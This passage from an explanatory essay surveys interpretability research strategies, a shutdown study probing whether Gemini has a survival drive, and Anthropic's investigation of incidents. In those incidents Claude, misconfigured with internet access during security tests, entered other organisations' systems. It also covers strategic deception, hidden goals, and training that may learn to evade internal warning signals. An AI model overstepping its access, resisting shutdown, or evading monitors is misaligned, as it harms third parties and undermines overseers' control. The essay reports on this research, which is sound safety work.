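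The Google DeepMind team had made a similar change a year earlier, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce their reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be or how useful a reduction would be. The team now wants each project to be tested on a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the real goal. One example is extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team acknowledges that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

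The two teams work somewhat differently. Lindsey's group uses features, probes and steering to explore a behaviour, following its curiosity until it understands it, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Google DeepMind team thinks this approach has worked unusually well for that group, but doesn't expect most researchers to be able to copy it.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, gives a personal defense of the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the resulting picture can be wrong. A debugger that shows the program's internal state often immediately reveals several false assumptions the programmer had made. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a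 safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. People who know why a method works have a better chance of foreseeing its failure.

Gao argues that progress towards full understanding can be measured through tests such as simulating neurons from their descriptions and ablating everything outside a circuit. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them over time. An intermediate goal would be a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018.

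One critic replied that no person could hold a complete explanation in mind, because these systems absorb so much of the world's detail. Even to answer a single question perfectly, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. This problem arises in practice, as with the backup heads in GPT-2's naming circuit. The critic still wanted some researchers to pursue the ambitious work, because it is more likely to apply to future systems.

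A defender of Gao's position pointed out a limit of the practical methods. If developers use an internal warning signal to decide how to train a model, training may favour versions that no longer trigger it, whether or not their behaviour has improved. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that when researchers judge internal methods against external ones that take less effort, they keep the methods that perform best, which may not be the ones that produced the most understanding.

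Google DeepMind responds that understanding can itself be the task if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. It agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, given how soon very capable AI may arrive.

The practical approach succeeded in the shutdown study, where a few changes to a prompt showed that a widely discussed result was poor evidence of a survival drive. The study also shows why Gao wants more than this approach, since prompts can't establish that Gemini has no preference at all for staying on. A developer about to give a model much more power might need to know whether it has one.

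### What AI agents do

Some supporters of full understanding expect AI agents to make it more feasible. Cammarata, for example, wants to test explanations of neurons with experiments "at agentic scale". In investigations of real incidents, agents already do much of the reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much agents can cover and how they can miss things.

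The incidents happened during security tests built by an outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, where it gained access to other organisations' systems. As in the shutdown study, investigators had to ask whether the model believed its situation was real, though in these incidents its actions had real victims.

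Anthropic first used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and they found a fourth incident there. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

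Finding known cases again is a sensible check, but four cases are too few to show that the scan misses little. A scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from the same partner's tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the scan would detect a different kind of incident. And Claude could review only what the first stage had flagged.

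The shutdown study used a different check. Gemini itself sorted the transcripts by whether the model's output raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. People then reviewed a sample of both its "yes" and "no" labels, because reviewing only the "yes" labels would not reveal the cases it had missed.

Agents can also run an investigation from start to finish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents using the baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. Such descriptions often contain invented details, so when the team audited Claude Opus 4.6, they checked what the descriptions suggested in other ways, including using other interpretability methods and changing the prompt.
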